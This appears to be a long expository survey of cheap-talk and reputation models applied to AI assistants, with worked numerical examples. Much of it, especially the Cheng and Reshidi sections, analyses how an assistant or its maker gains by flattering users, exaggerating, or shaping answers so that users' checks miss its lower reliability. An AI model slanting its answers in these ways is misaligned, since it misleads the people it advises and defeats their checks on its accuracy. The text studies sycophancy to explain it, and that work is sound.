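If the assistant could tell which kind of user it had, it would be honest with accuracy-seekers, whose approval is 1 when it criticises a bad plan and 0.75 when it praises one. It would praise every plan that a praise-seeker showed it. At q = 0.7, seven in ten users would get an honest answer, whereas none do when the assistant cannot tell users apart. The assistant's average approval would also rise from 0.93 to 1.

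At q = 0.85, the same knowledge makes the answers worse. An assistant that cannot tell users apart is honest with all of them, because the share of accuracy-seekers is above the cutoff, but one that can tell them apart gives the praise-seekers empty praise. More information about users therefore improves the answers in one population and worsens them in another. This matters when interpreting experiments that find language models agree with a user more when given context about her.

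The example's weakest assumption is that approval is a fixed habit. Accuracy-seekers who noticed that the assistant praises everything might stop rewarding praise, and the assistant could then win more approval by criticising bad plans. But if that made the assistant honest, these users would have reason to reward its praise again.

### Asking the assistant to be blunt

A user who wants accuracy can ask the assistant to "be blunt". The request takes no effort to type and the assistant cannot check whether the user means it, so it is also cheap talk, this time from user to assistant. Suppose that 70 of every 100 users are accuracy-seekers, that all of them make the request, and that no praise-seeker does. The assistant is then honest with those who ask and praises everyone else, just as it would if it could see their types.

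Now suppose that x praise-seekers in every 100 users copy the request for bluntness. Accuracy-seekers then make up 70 / (70 + x) of those who ask, and honesty is the assistant's best choice only while this share is at least 0.8, which requires x to be at most 17.5. If more praise-seekers copy the request, the assistant does better by praising every plan that comes with it, and accuracy-seekers can no longer get an honest answer by asking for one.

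A praise-seeker who just enjoys compliments has no reason to copy the request for bluntness, since she always gets praise without it and gets criticism four times in ten with it. Someone who needs the praise to convince a bank does have a reason. If the bank knows how the assistant behaves, praise that every plan receives leaves its estimate that the plan is good at 0.6, but praise given after an effective request for bluntness raises it to 1. If the bank lends only at a probability of 0.9 or more, she gets the loan six times in ten by making the request and never gets it otherwise. Other users may copy the request without any calculation, because they think of themselves as wanting honesty, and then give criticism a low rating.

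Fewer praise-seekers would copy a request to list only the plan's faults, since it offers them nothing they want. However, the assistant could list faults in any plan, good or bad, and the user would have to judge for herself how serious they were.

Praise-seekers in this example mostly stay away because they don't want the information. Requests are less useful for telling receivers apart when every receiver wants as much information as she can get. Chen (2009), in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, considers a receiver who privately knows how far her interests diverge from the expert's. The expert reveals more to people whose interests are close to its own, so a receiver with distant interests gains by claiming that hers are close. Since every receiver has reason to make this claim, the expert can't learn from it which kind of receiver it faces.

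Chen's main result concerns a receiver with private evidence about the state. In the investment example, suppose the assistant wants the user to invest a share of her savings that is 0.15 higher than is best for her, and she has either an encouraging or a discouraging hunch. The probability that it is encouraging rises from 1/4 when the best share is 0 to 3/4 when the best share is 1. If she tells the assistant that her hunch is discouraging and it believes her, it admits bad news only when the best share is below 0.132. If it believes that her hunch is encouraging, it admits bad news up to 0.25, because an optimistic user responds to good news by investing so much that, in more of the cases near the boundary, she exceeds even what the assistant wants.

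The more even division suits her whichever hunch she has. With a discouraging hunch, her expected loss is 0.0475 if the assistant knows about it and 0.0307 if the assistant takes her for an optimist. With an encouraging hunch, her expected loss is 0.055 if the assistant takes her for a pessimist and 0.039 if it takes her for an optimist. Every user would therefore claim to be optimistic, and the claim would carry no information. Chen proves that, under mild conditions, the receiver does not truthfully reveal her evidence first in any equilibrium. Partial revelation is possible but rare. In Chen's example, it works with a bias of 0.2499 but fails with a bias of 0.249.

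### When the user's own knowledge makes advice worse

The receiver's knowledge also affects the advice when she keeps it to herself. *Expert advice for amateurs* (Lai, 2014) studies a receiver who can tell only whether the state is above or below a threshold that the expert does not know. This knowledge makes her react less to the expert's advice, and the expert responds by giving more biased advice.

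The investment example with a bias of 0.12 shows why, in a simpler version where the threshold is one half and both sides know it. When the user knew nothing, the assistant admitted bad news if the best share was below 0.26, because good news would have led her to invest 0.63. Now she knows that the best share is below one half, so she takes good news to mean a share between 0.26 and 0.50 and invests only 0.38. If the best share is 0.20, the assistant wants her to invest 0.32, and because 0.38 is close to that, it gives her good news.

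The old boundary is therefore no longer an equilibrium. In the new equilibrium, the assistant reports bad news only when the best share is within 0.01 of the bottom of the half she already knows it lies in. Her expected loss is 0.0196, lower than the 0.035 of the user who knew nothing. But it would be only 0.0208 if she ignored the assistant, so its advice now barely helps her.

Lai finds that some receivers end up worse off than if they had known nothing, although in examples with moderate bias a receiver who does not yet know her threshold always expects to gain from the information. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example in which having information makes the receiver worse off even on average. The state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the expert wants an action 1/3 higher than the receiver does. When the receiver has no information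 of her own, the expert honestly reports state 0 and gives the same report for the other two states. In state 0 the expert prefers an action of 1/3, and claiming a higher state would lead to an action of 3/4, which is further from 1/3 than the action of 0 that follows an honest report.

Then she acquires a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time and never confuses 0 with 1. If the state is 0 and the expert claims that it is higher, her signal will probably read 0. She then concludes that the state is 1/2 and chooses 1/2. Otherwise her signal reads 1/2 and she chooses 0.65. The expert's expected loss from lying falls to 0.050, compared with 0.111 from honesty, so it lies and its messages carry no information. Her own expected loss rises from 0.042 to 0.071. She would be better off if she could commit to doing no research, but once the expert has spoken, she always gains by doing the research.

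Moreno de Barreda separates two effects of the receiver's signal in a model where the state can take any value from 0 to 1. The signal lets the receiver choose sensibly even after a vague message, so vagueness harms the expert less. It also makes the receiver's action harder to predict, and an expert who dislikes risk can reduce that uncertainty by being more precise. The first effect outweighs the second for every symmetric signal in the model. A sufficiently accurate signal ends communication completely, however small the expert's bias.

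The result can be even starker when the number of possible states is limited. In *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* (2016), Ishida and Shimizu find that a receiver who is as well informed as the sender learns nothing from the sender's message, even when their interests are almost identical. Moreno de Barreda explains that the message changes the receiver's decision only when it contradicts the receiver's own evidence. Such a contradiction leaves the truth uncertain, and in Ishida and Shimizu's model the two sides disagree about what to do only when the truth is uncertain.

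A private hunch can even change what the messages are about. With the same bias of 0.15 and the same hunches, Chen finds an equilibrium in which one message means the best share is extreme, either below 0.109 or above 0.905, and the other means it is moderate. After the first message, the user invests 0.28 if her hunch is discouraging and 0.68 if it is encouraging. The assistant will rely on her hunch in extreme cases because the hunch is then more likely to point the right way. Chen compares this to an estate agent who says "it is up to you" when an offer is unusually low or high, and presses the owner to sell when it is in between. A non-committal reply may therefore contain information if the user has some of her own to combine with it.

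### When the user's own knowledge makes advice better

In the cases where advice got worse, the user's evidence moved her beliefs back towards the truth after a false message, which made lying safer for the sender. *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) reverses this by assuming that her evidence is either exactly right or pure noise, and that she can't tell which. For example, a user might have read one article about her trade without knowing whether it was accurate or invented.

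If the assistant's answer agrees with the article, the user trusts the article more and moves towards it. If the answer conflicts with the article, she dismisses the article and follows the assistant completely. True answers are more likely to agree with the article, so she reacts more strongly to false answers than to true ones. A false encouraging answer therefore moves her further than the assistant wants, which discourages lying.

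With a bias of 0.25, an uninformed user can learn nothing from the assistant. Ishida and Shimizu show that any chance of a correct signal makes an equilibrium with two intervals possible. But when the article is right half the time, solving their conditions shows that the assistant can credibly admit bad news in at most the bottom 2.6 per cent of cases.

Moreno de Barreda describes earlier work in which private knowledge helps in other ways. In Seidmann (1990), private knowledge separates senders who rank the receiver's actions identically but differ in how they value gambles. For example, suppose an assistant knows whether a plan is steady or risky. Users invest half their savings if they believe the plan is steady. If they believe it is risky, the bold half of users invest everything and the cautious half invest nothing. The assistant's maker always prefers a larger investment. A user who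 invests half their savings earns the maker 3 if the plan is steady and 1 if it is risky, while a user who invests everything earns the maker 4 in either case.

If the assistant calls the plan risky, the maker has an even chance of getting 4 or 0, which is worth 2 on average. If it calls the plan steady, the maker gets 3 when the plan really is steady and 1 when it isn't. The assistant is therefore honest in both cases. If it could see that a user was bold, it would call every plan risky to get all her savings. Unlike in the example with 70 per cent accuracy-seekers, the assistant is honest here only because it does not know whom it is advising, so a memory of the user's past conversations could end that honesty.

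In Watson (1996), the expert and the receiver hold complementary information. Suppose an assistant knows whether a product sells better to tourists or to locals, and only the user knows which of the two her town has. An assistant that wants her to invest cannot tell which answer would persuade her, so even a small stake in her success is enough to make it report what it knows. In Olszewski (2004), the expert wants to appear honest, and the receiver checks what he tells her against her own information.

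So the user's knowledge tends to hurt when it is a weaker version of what the assistant knows, and it can help when it complements the assistant's knowledge, tests it, or makes her reaction hard to predict. A business owner probably has both kinds, with general reading about the restaurant trade that duplicates what the assistant knows and knowledge of her own suppliers that the assistant lacks.

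### Advice that works whatever the user knows

An assistant can rarely rule out that a user knows something, so it matters whether an equilibrium survives when the user has a very weak private hint, such as a rumour about a competitor. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, answer this for two possible states and a sender that cares only about the receiver's action. The sender's best cheap-talk payoff survives every sufficiently weak hint if and only if either the sender could get the same payoff by staying silent or one of its messages reveals the state with certainty.

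The think tank in the previous section meets this condition because it recommends its less preferred reform only when that reform is good. It randomizes between messages only in that state, so it needs to be indifferent between them only in that state.

In their example of failure, a sender earns 4 if the receiver adopts policy 1, 3 if he adopts policy 0, and 1 if he does nothing. The receiver starts out 50 per cent sure of each state and adopts a policy if he becomes at least 60 per cent sure that it suits the state. But if he becomes at least 80 per cent sure that the state is 0, he takes a drastic step that earns the sender nothing. The sender therefore wants to make him sure enough of state 0 to adopt policy 0, but less than 80 per cent sure. To do this, it has to send both messages in both states, so it must be indifferent between them in each state.

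A weak hint makes that impossible at the old payoff of 3. Arguing for policy 1 succeeds more often when the state is 1, because the receiver's hint then tends to support the argument. So if the sender is indifferent in state 0, it strictly prefers to argue for policy 1 in state 1. It then argues for policy 0 only in state 0, so that argument reveals the state and triggers the drastic step. Another equilibrium gives the sender 2 when the hint is equally reliable in both states, but for some hints that are more reliable in one state than the other, the sender can get little more than the 1 it would get by staying silent.

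For an assistant, the robust pattern would be to criticise only bad plans, even if it also praises some of them. If its praise and criticism are both somewhat unreliable, the pattern is more likely to depend on users knowing nothing.

### One message for two audiences

An assistant that gives the same answer to different types of user is like a speaker addressing several listeners at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked how a second audience changes what a speaker can credibly tell the first. In *one-sided discipline*, the speaker is truthful in public, even though only one audience could have believed the speaker in private. In *subversion*, one audience could have believed the speaker in private, but the presence of the other prevents the speaker from being credible in public.

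Discipline and subversion both occur in the example with two kinds of user. At q = 0.85, the presence of accuracy-seekers disciplines the assistant, so it gives praise-seekers honest answers that it would never give them if it dealt with them separately. At q = 0.7, the presence of praise-seekers subverts the assistant's communication with accuracy-seekers.

Farrell and Gibbons also describe *mutual discipline*, in which neither audience could trust what the speaker says in private, but both can trust what it says to them together. Suppose an assistant reports on a shop's profits to a bank and a landlord on the owner's behalf. If they believe profits are high, the bank lends more and the landlord charges more rent. When profits are high, the owner gains 3 if the bank believes they are high and loses 1 if the landlord does. When profits are low, she loses 1 if the bank believes they are low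 and gains 3 if the landlord does. In separate private reports, the assistant would always tell the bank that profits are high and the landlord that they are low, so neither would learn anything. In a single report to both, the owner does better by 2 if the assistant tells the truth than if it lies, whether profits are high or low, so both can trust the report.

An assistant that can write a separate version for each reader loses this form of credibility. The bank could restore it by insisting on the same document the landlord receives, if it can verify that the two copies are identical.

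### Users who believe everything and users who don't

Users also differ in how well they understand the assistant's incentives. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) and Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) analysed audiences that include both naive receivers, who take claims literally, and sophisticated receivers, who work out how much the sender inflates those claims.

A simple version shows how the two groups affect each other. Return to the assistant that wants users to invest b more than the best amount s, and suppose that it can name any figure, however high. A share n of users invest whatever it recommends. The rest know that it inflates every figure by some amount k and subtract k. If the assistant recommends m, the average investment is therefore m − (1 − n)k. With quadratic losses, the assistant wants this average to equal s + b. In equilibrium m is s + k, so the average is s + nk, and

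k = b / n

With b at 0.12, the assistant inflates by 0.12 if every user is naive, by 0.24 if half are, and by 0.48 if a quarter are. Sophisticated users learn the best amount exactly, which they could not do if everyone were sophisticated. But when half of users are naive, each naive user invests 0.24 too much. If the assistant could identify the naive users, it would have no reason to inflate by more than 0.12, since that is enough to make them invest the amount it wants.

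Warning some users about the assistant's slant therefore protects those who hear the warning but harms those who don't, because the assistant exaggerates more to offset the warned users' discounting. In this model, the average excess investment across all users stays at b as long as any naive users remain. Warnings that reach only the better informed may therefore leave the total harm unchanged and concentrate it on fewer people.

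The model exaggerates this effect by letting claims rise without limit. On a scale with a maximum, high claims reach the maximum and become indistinguishable, as they do with the lying costs in Kartik's model. Real users also don't divide neatly into these two groups, and in experiments people discount advice they expect to be slanted.

### An adviser who does not know whether the client has asked an AI

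*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who must advise a client without knowing whether she has also consulted a personal AI, which she does with probability p. The adviser could be a human professional or a company's decision-support system, and can predict what the AI would tell the client, for example by asking it the same question. The client then averages her own first estimate with whatever advice she has received, weighting each source by how much she trusts it.

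Suppose the adviser correctly believes that a shop will have 60 customers a day and wants the client to believe this too. The client's own first estimate is also 60, but her personal AI would tell her 90. She gives her own estimate a weight of 1, the adviser's a weight of 3 and the AI's, if she consults it, a weight of 4. An adviser who knew she had not consulted the AI would say 60, but one who knew she had would say 20, because her weighted average would then be (60 + 3 × 20 + 4 × 90) / 8 = 60.

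If there is a one-half chance that she has consulted the AI, the adviser's best figure is 52. Her estimate ends up at 54 if she hasn't and at 72 if she has. The adviser only wants her estimate to be accurate, yet gives her a figure that is too low and leaves her with a wrong estimate in both cases.

Liu and Sinchaisri measure the AI's influence by t, its weight divided by the combined weight of the adviser and the client's first estimate. Here t is 4/4, or 1. The adviser's smallest possible expected squared error is

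p(1 − p)t² / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p)

multiplied by the square of the gap between the AI's figure and the adviser's target. In the example this is 0.1 × 30², or 90. The error is zero if clients never consult an AI or always do, and with t = 1 it is largest when two thirds of them do. It also grows with the client's trust in the AI, which will be higher if she thinks the AI knows personal facts that the adviser doesn't.

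The adviser's attempt to offset the AI is weak when the client hardly trusts the AI, because there is little to correct. It is also weak when the client's trust is very high, because the adviser then has too little influence to correct anything. The client's mistaken first estimate causes no lasting error, since the adviser knows about it and can allow for it fully.

The client in this model naively treats the adviser's figure as an honest but noisy estimate and does not consider why it is so low, so the solution is not an equilibrium in the sense used for cheap talk. If the adviser's target is the truth, she could remove the problem by telling the adviser whether she has asked an AI. She would have no reason to lie, because an accurate answer brings her to 60 either way. If the adviser's target suits someone else, she might prefer not to say.

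Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants. They tested a simple rule that shifts the adviser's figure to cancel the personal AI's error. The rule assumes that people weight the two recommendations equally and ignore their own first forecast. It reduced the average error of the final forecasts but did not remove it. When participants saw advice from both sources, they gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight.

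## Theory: agreeing with the user in order to look reliable

An adviser may gain by agreeing with a client even if nobody rewards agreement itself. A client who can't tell good advice from bad may judge her adviser by how well the advice fits what she already believes, which gives an adviser who depends on her good opinion a reason to make it fit. Between 1993 and 2006, economists built several models of such motives in employees, policy advisers, newspapers and forecasters. In December 2026 Cheng and Reshidi applied the idea to AI companies. But they concluded that if users check all answers equally often, a company that wants its model to look reliable should make it exaggerate, moving its answers further from the user's view than the evidence warrants. Sycophancy helps the company only if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones.

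### Pay for matching the boss's opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm evaluates their work subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number, and an employee can work to find evidence about it. The boss can judge the employee's work only by comparing it with his own rougher estimate. To encourage effort, he pays the employee more the closer their estimates are.

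Suppose the number is how many customers a new shop will have each day. The boss thinks 100, the employee's research points to 40, and the research deserves twice the weight of the boss's estimate. If the employee doesn't know the boss's figure, he does best to report 40. The boss's estimate is right on average, so the employee's best guess at that estimate is also his best guess at the truth. If he finds out that the boss thinks 100, his best estimate becomes 60, but he earns most by reporting 100, which he could have done without the research.

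Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports, so conformity in this setting comes from a poor pay scheme.

The post on Overcoming Bias raises a different objection. A boss who understood the model would hide his opinion until the employee reported, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Users of AI assistants also tend to reveal their opinions before they get an answer, though probably for the simpler reason that people mention what they think when they ask a question.

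### Avoiding the answer a biased adviser would give

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied advisers who fear looking biased. An adviser recommends for or against something, the client acts and sees how it turns out, and the same adviser later advises her on a second matter. A good adviser shares the client's interests exactly, while a biased one always wants her to do the same thing, such as invest. The client doesn't know which kind she has.

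Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be good or biased, her evidence is right three times in four, and a biased adviser recommends every investment. If she recommends an investment that does badly, the client's probability that she is good falls from 0.50 to 0.20. If the investment does well, the probability still falls, to 0.43, because biased advisers recommend investments more often than good ones do. If she advises against investing, the probability rises to 1 whatever happens. A good adviser with favourable evidence therefore damages her reputation by reporting it, even when she is right.

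She cares about this only because she wants the client to believe her next time. If a biased adviser gives equal weight to both decisions, Morris's formulas imply that, with these numbers, a good adviser keeps telling the truth until the second decision matters about 12 times as much as the first. Beyond that, she can't always be honest in equilibrium, and Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the first piece of advice carries no information. The more often good advisers warn against investing, the less information a warning carries about the investment, so a false warning does less harm and becomes more tempting.

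Concern for reputation also has benefits in this model. A biased adviser may sometimes give honest advice to protect her reputation, and the client may learn whom to trust. Morris finds that the client can end up better or worse off overall.

The direction of the slant depends on which bias the user suspects. If she suspects that an assistant's maker earns commission on investments, the assistant has a reason to sound pessimistic about investing. If she suspects it of flattery, it can improve its reputation by criticising her. It leans towards her view only if she suspects a bias against that view, as a conservative might with an assistant she believes to be left-wing. Bluntness does not prove honesty, since Chen and Ishida (2014) extended Morris's analysis and found circumstances in which unbiased experts take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputation.

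Morris's result also requires that the suspected bias run in one known direction and that the adviser be unable to prove what evidence she saw. If she could prove it, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. If clients suspected biases in both directions and advisers had more than two messages to choose from, the messages would cluster in the middle. A company whose users suspect it of opposite political leanings might produce bland answers for this reason.

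### Conforming when there are only two answers

In Morris's model the client doubts the adviser's motives. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, assumed instead that consumers doubt a source's quality. A consumer who is unsure how good a newspaper is thinks better of it when its reports match what she expected. Newspapers therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, which can leave everyone in the market worse off.

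A numerical example shows why a rational person would judge a source this way. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her business plan is sound. She consults an assistant that is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong assistant always knows the truth and reports it, while a weak one has evidence that is right 90 per cent of the time. The strong assistant calls 80 per cent of such plans sound. A weak assistant that reports its evidence honestly calls 74 per cent of them sound, because it mistakes more sound plans for unsound ones than the reverse. Hearing "sound" therefore raises her probability that the assistant is strong from 0.50 to 0.52, and hearing "unsound" lowers it to 0.43, even though she has not checked whether the answer is right.

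A weak assistant that cared only about this probability would gain by saying "sound" more often. It can match the strong assistant's 80 per cent by praising 23 per cent of the plans its evidence counts against. At that point neither answer affects its reputation, so it has no reason to go further. It then praises 31 per cent of unsound plans, up from 10 per cent when it was honest. If the user had thought sound and unsound plans equally likely, both assistants would have praised half of all plans, and the weak one would have had nothing to gain by conforming.

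Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when consumers receive independent evidence about the truth. In the example, suppose the user always finds out later whether her plan was sound. The strong assistant is never wrong, so a single mistake shows that an assistant is weak. When the weak assistant's evidence counts against a plan, the plan is unsound 69 per cent of the time. An honest answer is therefore more likely than praise to prove correct, so the weak assistant now answers honestly.

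### Experts who don't know how good they are

Checking doesn't always have that effect. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) considered an expert who wants to look well informed but doesn't know her own ability, and whose evaluator always learns the truth. They proved that she can't fully reveal her evidence in equilibrium except under very special conditions.

With only two states, those conditions are easy to meet. Experts can report honestly if their average accuracy is at least as high as the prior probability of the more likely state. If 80 per cent of plans are sound and experts are right 85 per cent of the time on average, they can report honestly. If they are right only 75 per cent of the time, an expert whose evidence counts against a plan is still more likely to be right if she calls it sound. Every expert then has a reason to say "sound", so the word carries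 no information.

When reports are on a continuous scale, the expert usually moves hers towards what people already expect. Suppose everyone expects 100 customers, an expert's evidence alone points to 40, and the two deserve equal weight, so her best estimate is 70. The evaluator assumes she will report the number her evidence alone points to, and will judge her by how close that number is to the outcome. Since she expects the outcome to be near 70, she does better by claiming that her evidence points to 70. An evaluator who believed her would combine this with the prior expectation of 100 and arrive at 85 instead of 70.

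In equilibrium, the evaluator anticipates this, and the expert can convey only part of what she knows. *Professional Advice*, an earlier paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), found that the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages. The expert can say credibly whether her evidence points up or down, but not how strongly. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that reporters were more truthful when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honesty. Both results fit the theory, although participants also behaved in ways it doesn't predict.

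If the expert knows her own ability, she can have a reason to slant her report away from the common view instead of toward it. An able expert has good reason to depart from the common view, so her best estimates tend to be more extreme. If the evaluator expects her to report her best estimate, she can look more able by exaggerating it.

### The gap between advertised and actual reliability

Cheng and Reshidi start from a similar situation, in which the company knows how reliable its model is in the user's field. The user sees an answer but doesn't know whether the model that gave it is as precise as advertised or less precise.

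The user and the company share a normally distributed prior belief about some number. The fraction β again measures how far a model's evidence moves its best estimate away from the user's prior view. A model as good as advertised has a high β, its *advertised precision*, and always reports its best estimate. The actual model has a lower β in the user's field, its *domain precision*, and the company chooses how the model's best estimate becomes an answer. The company may stretch or shrink the estimate's distance from the user's prior view, but a higher estimate must produce a higher answer.

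In the paper's numerical example, advertised precision is 0.97 and domain precision is 0.3. Suppose the owner of a new shop expects 100 customers a day, with a standard deviation of 20. Honest answers from a model as good as advertised would have a standard deviation of about 20 around her figure and would typically be off by 3 or 4 customers. Honest answers from the actual model would have a standard deviation of 11, because its evidence deserves little weight, and would typically be off by about 17.

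An answer far from the user's opinion is therefore evidence of a good model. If both models were honest, an answer of exactly 100 would be 0.56 times as likely from the advertised model as from the actual one. An answer of 80 or 120 would be 1.8 times as likely, and one of 50 or 150 about 740 times as likely. A model that repeated the user's opinion would look worse than an honest one.

The company maximises the expected logarithm of the odds the user assigns to having the advertised model. Cheng and Reshidi justify this by imagining a user who asks many questions, adds up the evidence from each answer, and leaves once she is convinced enough that the model is worse than advertised. The company keeps her longest by minimising the average evidence of this per question.

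The user may check an answer, in which case she learns the truth. The company commits to its policy in advance, and she knows the policy. Its expected loss per answer then has three parts:

loss = (a) mismatch + (b) D₀ × P(check) + (c) E[check × (answer − best estimate)²] / (2v)

Part (a) measures how far the distribution of the model's answers differs from the advertised model's. It arises even without checks, because the user knows the company's policy and so knows how often the model gives each kind of answer. Part (b) is the damage from the actual model being less precise than the advertised one. Even its honest answers tend to be further from the truth, and D₀ is the average damage when a check reveals this. Part (c) is the extra damage from checks when the company has moved the answer away from the model's best estimate. The constant v is the variance of the advertised model's errors,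 so distortion does more damage when the advertised model is more precise.

With values of 0.3 and 0.97, each honest answer lowers the log odds by 0.24 through part (a), which reduces the odds by about a fifth. D₀ is 9.6, so a check lowers the log odds by about 40 times as much. A miss of 17 customers is ordinary for the actual model but about five standard deviations for the advertised one.

### Why honesty never pays, and equal checking leads to exaggeration

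Suppose first that the user checks every answer with the same probability. The company can't affect part (b), so it trades off part (a) against part (c). Cheng and Reshidi show that the company does best to multiply the distance between the user's view and the model's best estimate by a fixed factor, which is always greater than 1. The table shows this for two best estimates for the shop.

| Share of answers checked | Stretch factor | Answer if best estimate is 90 | Answer if best estimate is 70 |
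|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 82 | 46 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 88 | 64 |
| All | 1.06 | 89 | 68 |

Without checks, the factor is the square root of 0.97/0.3, which makes the model's answers vary exactly as much as the advertised model's would. Checks penalize large distortions, so the factor falls, but it never reaches 1. This is because the gain from looking bolder is proportional to the distortion, while the damage when a check reveals it grows with the distortion's square, so a very small distortion does almost no damage.

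Honesty isn't optimal under any other pattern of checking either. For it to be optimal, the threat of checks would have to cancel the company's incentive to imitate the advertised model at every possible answer. The further an answer is from the user's view, the more it suggests the better model. This advantage grows without limit, but the cost of checking an honest answer can never exceed D₀.

The distortion is less serious in this example than the theorem makes it sound. When the user checks every answer, a model whose best estimate is 90 customers reports 89.4, a difference no shop owner would notice. Even when the user checks only a quarter of the answers, the distortion is much smaller than the model's ordinary error of 17 customers.

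### Why a yes-or-no question gives the opposite result

In both Gentzkow and Shapiro's model and Cheng and Reshidi's, the weaker source imitates a better one in order to look good. Gentzkow and Shapiro's weak source does this by conforming, and Cheng and Reshidi's by exaggerating, because the better source's answers follow a different pattern in each model. When the answer is "sound" or "unsound" and most plans are sound, the better source gives the expected answer more often, 80 per cent of the time compared with 74. When the answer is a number of customers, the better source's answers are further from the expected one on average.

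The form of the answer matters as well as the number of possible states. Suppose the two assistants in the business-plan example gave probabilities. The strong one would say that the plan is sound with probability 0 or 100 per cent. The weak one, if honest, would say 31 or 97 per cent. Either figure would reveal that it is the weak one, so to look strong it would have to claim certainty. A concern for reputation now produces overconfidence, even though the question still has only two possible answers.

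Researchers could test this by asking a model about the same case twice, once for a verdict and once for an estimate. If users never check the answers and reputation is the model's only motive, its verdicts should lean towards the user's view and its estimates away from it. A model trained simply to agree should lean towards the user's view both times.

### When users check surprising answers more often

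The shop owner might accept an answer near 100 but check an answer of 60. Agreement then has a new advantage for the company, because it avoids a check that would reveal the model's lower precision. This effect enters through part (b) of the loss. Cheng and Reshidi combine parts (a) and (b) into a single target for the company to imitate, which is the advertised model's distribution of answers with each answer discounted according to how often users check it. If users check distant answers more, the discount shifts the target towards the user's view. If the target then puts more answers near her view than honest reporting would, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some estimates.

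In their example, the probability of a check is zero for an answer that matches the user's view and rises to a quarter for distant answers. For the shop, the chance of a check is 2 per cent for an answer 2 customers from the owner's figure, 12 per cent for one 5 away, and 23 per cent for one 10 away. The most heavily checked answers keep only 9 per cent of their original weight in the target. Cheng and Reshidi computed the optimal policy numerically. It moves the answer towards the user's view whenever the model's best estimate is within about 15 customers of that view, which happens in about 85 per cent of cases.

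In the remaining cases, the model still exaggerates. The probability of a check has levelled off, so a bolder answer looks more like the advertised model and attracts hardly any extra scrutiny. The model is sycophantic where the probability of a check rises steeply with distance from the user's view. If checks became more frequent only at some distance from that view, the model would exaggerate small disagreements, play down medium ones and exaggerate large ones.

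The trade-off is easiest to follow when the advertised model is almost perfect, because the company's loss is then proportional to the probability of a check multiplied by the expected squared gap between the answer and the truth. Suppose the owner's view is 100 customers and the model's best estimate is 80. She checks 20 per cent of answers that match her view, and half a percentage point more for each customer of difference. If the answer is 80, she checks with probability 0.30 and the expected squared gap is 280, for a loss of 84. If the answer is 82.5, the expected squared gap rises to 286.25, but the probability of a check falls to 0.2875, so the loss is 82.3 and the company prefers this answer.

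If the user never checked an answer that matched her view, and checked other answers more often the more they surprised her, the AI's best policy in this limit would be to repeat her opinion every time.

### Differences between topics

Cheng and Reshidi built the model partly to explain why sycophancy varies by topic. They cite Çelebi and colleagues (2026), who found that AI models adopted a wrong answer from a self-described expert more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. They also cite Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), who found more sycophancy on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer.

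In the model, sycophancy becomes more common as advertised precision approaches 1, because a check then reveals more. Sycophancy disappears as domain precision rises to the advertised level. In the shop example, raising domain precision from 0.3 to 0.96 cuts the incentive to look bolder to about 1/67 of what it was, and the damage from a check to about 1/400. The AI then has little reason to avoid checks, and the small remaining distortion is exaggeration.

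Sycophancy also disappears as domain precision falls towards zero. If a model knows almost nothing about a topic, nearly all its honest answers would match the user's own figure. That would reveal the model's ignorance, so the company has to spread the answers out.

The effect of a larger gap between advertised and actual precision on sycophancy therefore depends on what causes the gap. If the company widens it by advertising higher precision, checks become more damaging and sycophancy spreads. If the gap widens because the model knows less about a topic, exaggeration eventually replaces sycophancy.

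These results concern how often a model is sycophantic. The average size of its shift towards the user's view depends on the ratio of its remaining uncertainty to the variation in its honest answers, which is 2.3 on a topic with a domain precision of 0.3 and 0.67 on one with a precision of 0.6. If advertised precision is high enough, and users check equally surprising answers equally often on both topics, the model shifts its answers more on the topic it knows less about, relative to the usual variation in its honest answers there. This is compatible with the claim that sycophancy disappears in a model that knows nothing, because the first result holds as advertised precision rises with the two topics fixed, while the second holds as the model's knowledge of the topic falls towards zero with advertised precision fixed.

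The evidence on law and mathematics fits the theory, since an assistant's knowledge of elementary mathematics is probably close to what its maker advertises. But simpler explanations fit the evidence just as well. An assistant that is unsure of the law has more reason to defer to someone who claims to be an expert, and on matters of opinion, no right answer conflicts with agreeing. Exaggerated disagreement with users would be stronger evidence, because the theory predicts it on the topics an assistant knows least about, while a direct reward for agreement gives an assistant no reason to overstate its disagreement.

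### How much depends on the assumptions

Cheng and Reshidi's most doubtful assumption is that users check surprising answers more often. People may well do this, but someone who only wants an accurate figure should check the answers that agree with her expectations, because she would learn most from those. Suppose the shop owner thinks she is equally likely to be using either model and expects both to be honest. The standard deviation of her remaining uncertainty is about 14 customers after an answer of 100, about 10 after an answer of 80, and less than 4 after an answer of 50. The last figure is so low because an answer that extreme almost certainly comes from the better model.

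Checking surprising answers more can still be rational if the stakes are higher for them. For example, an employee whose firm blames her for errors only when she departs from standard practice has little reason to check advice that supports it. Cheng and Reshidi work out how quickly the stakes must rise to outweigh the falling uncertainty, but they assume that the model reports honestly. They don't solve for a user who knows the model is sycophantic and chooses when to check. The company's policy is therefore a best response to the user's habit of checking surprising answers more, but the policy and the habit need not form an equilibrium, because a user who knew that agreeable answers were slanted might start checking those.

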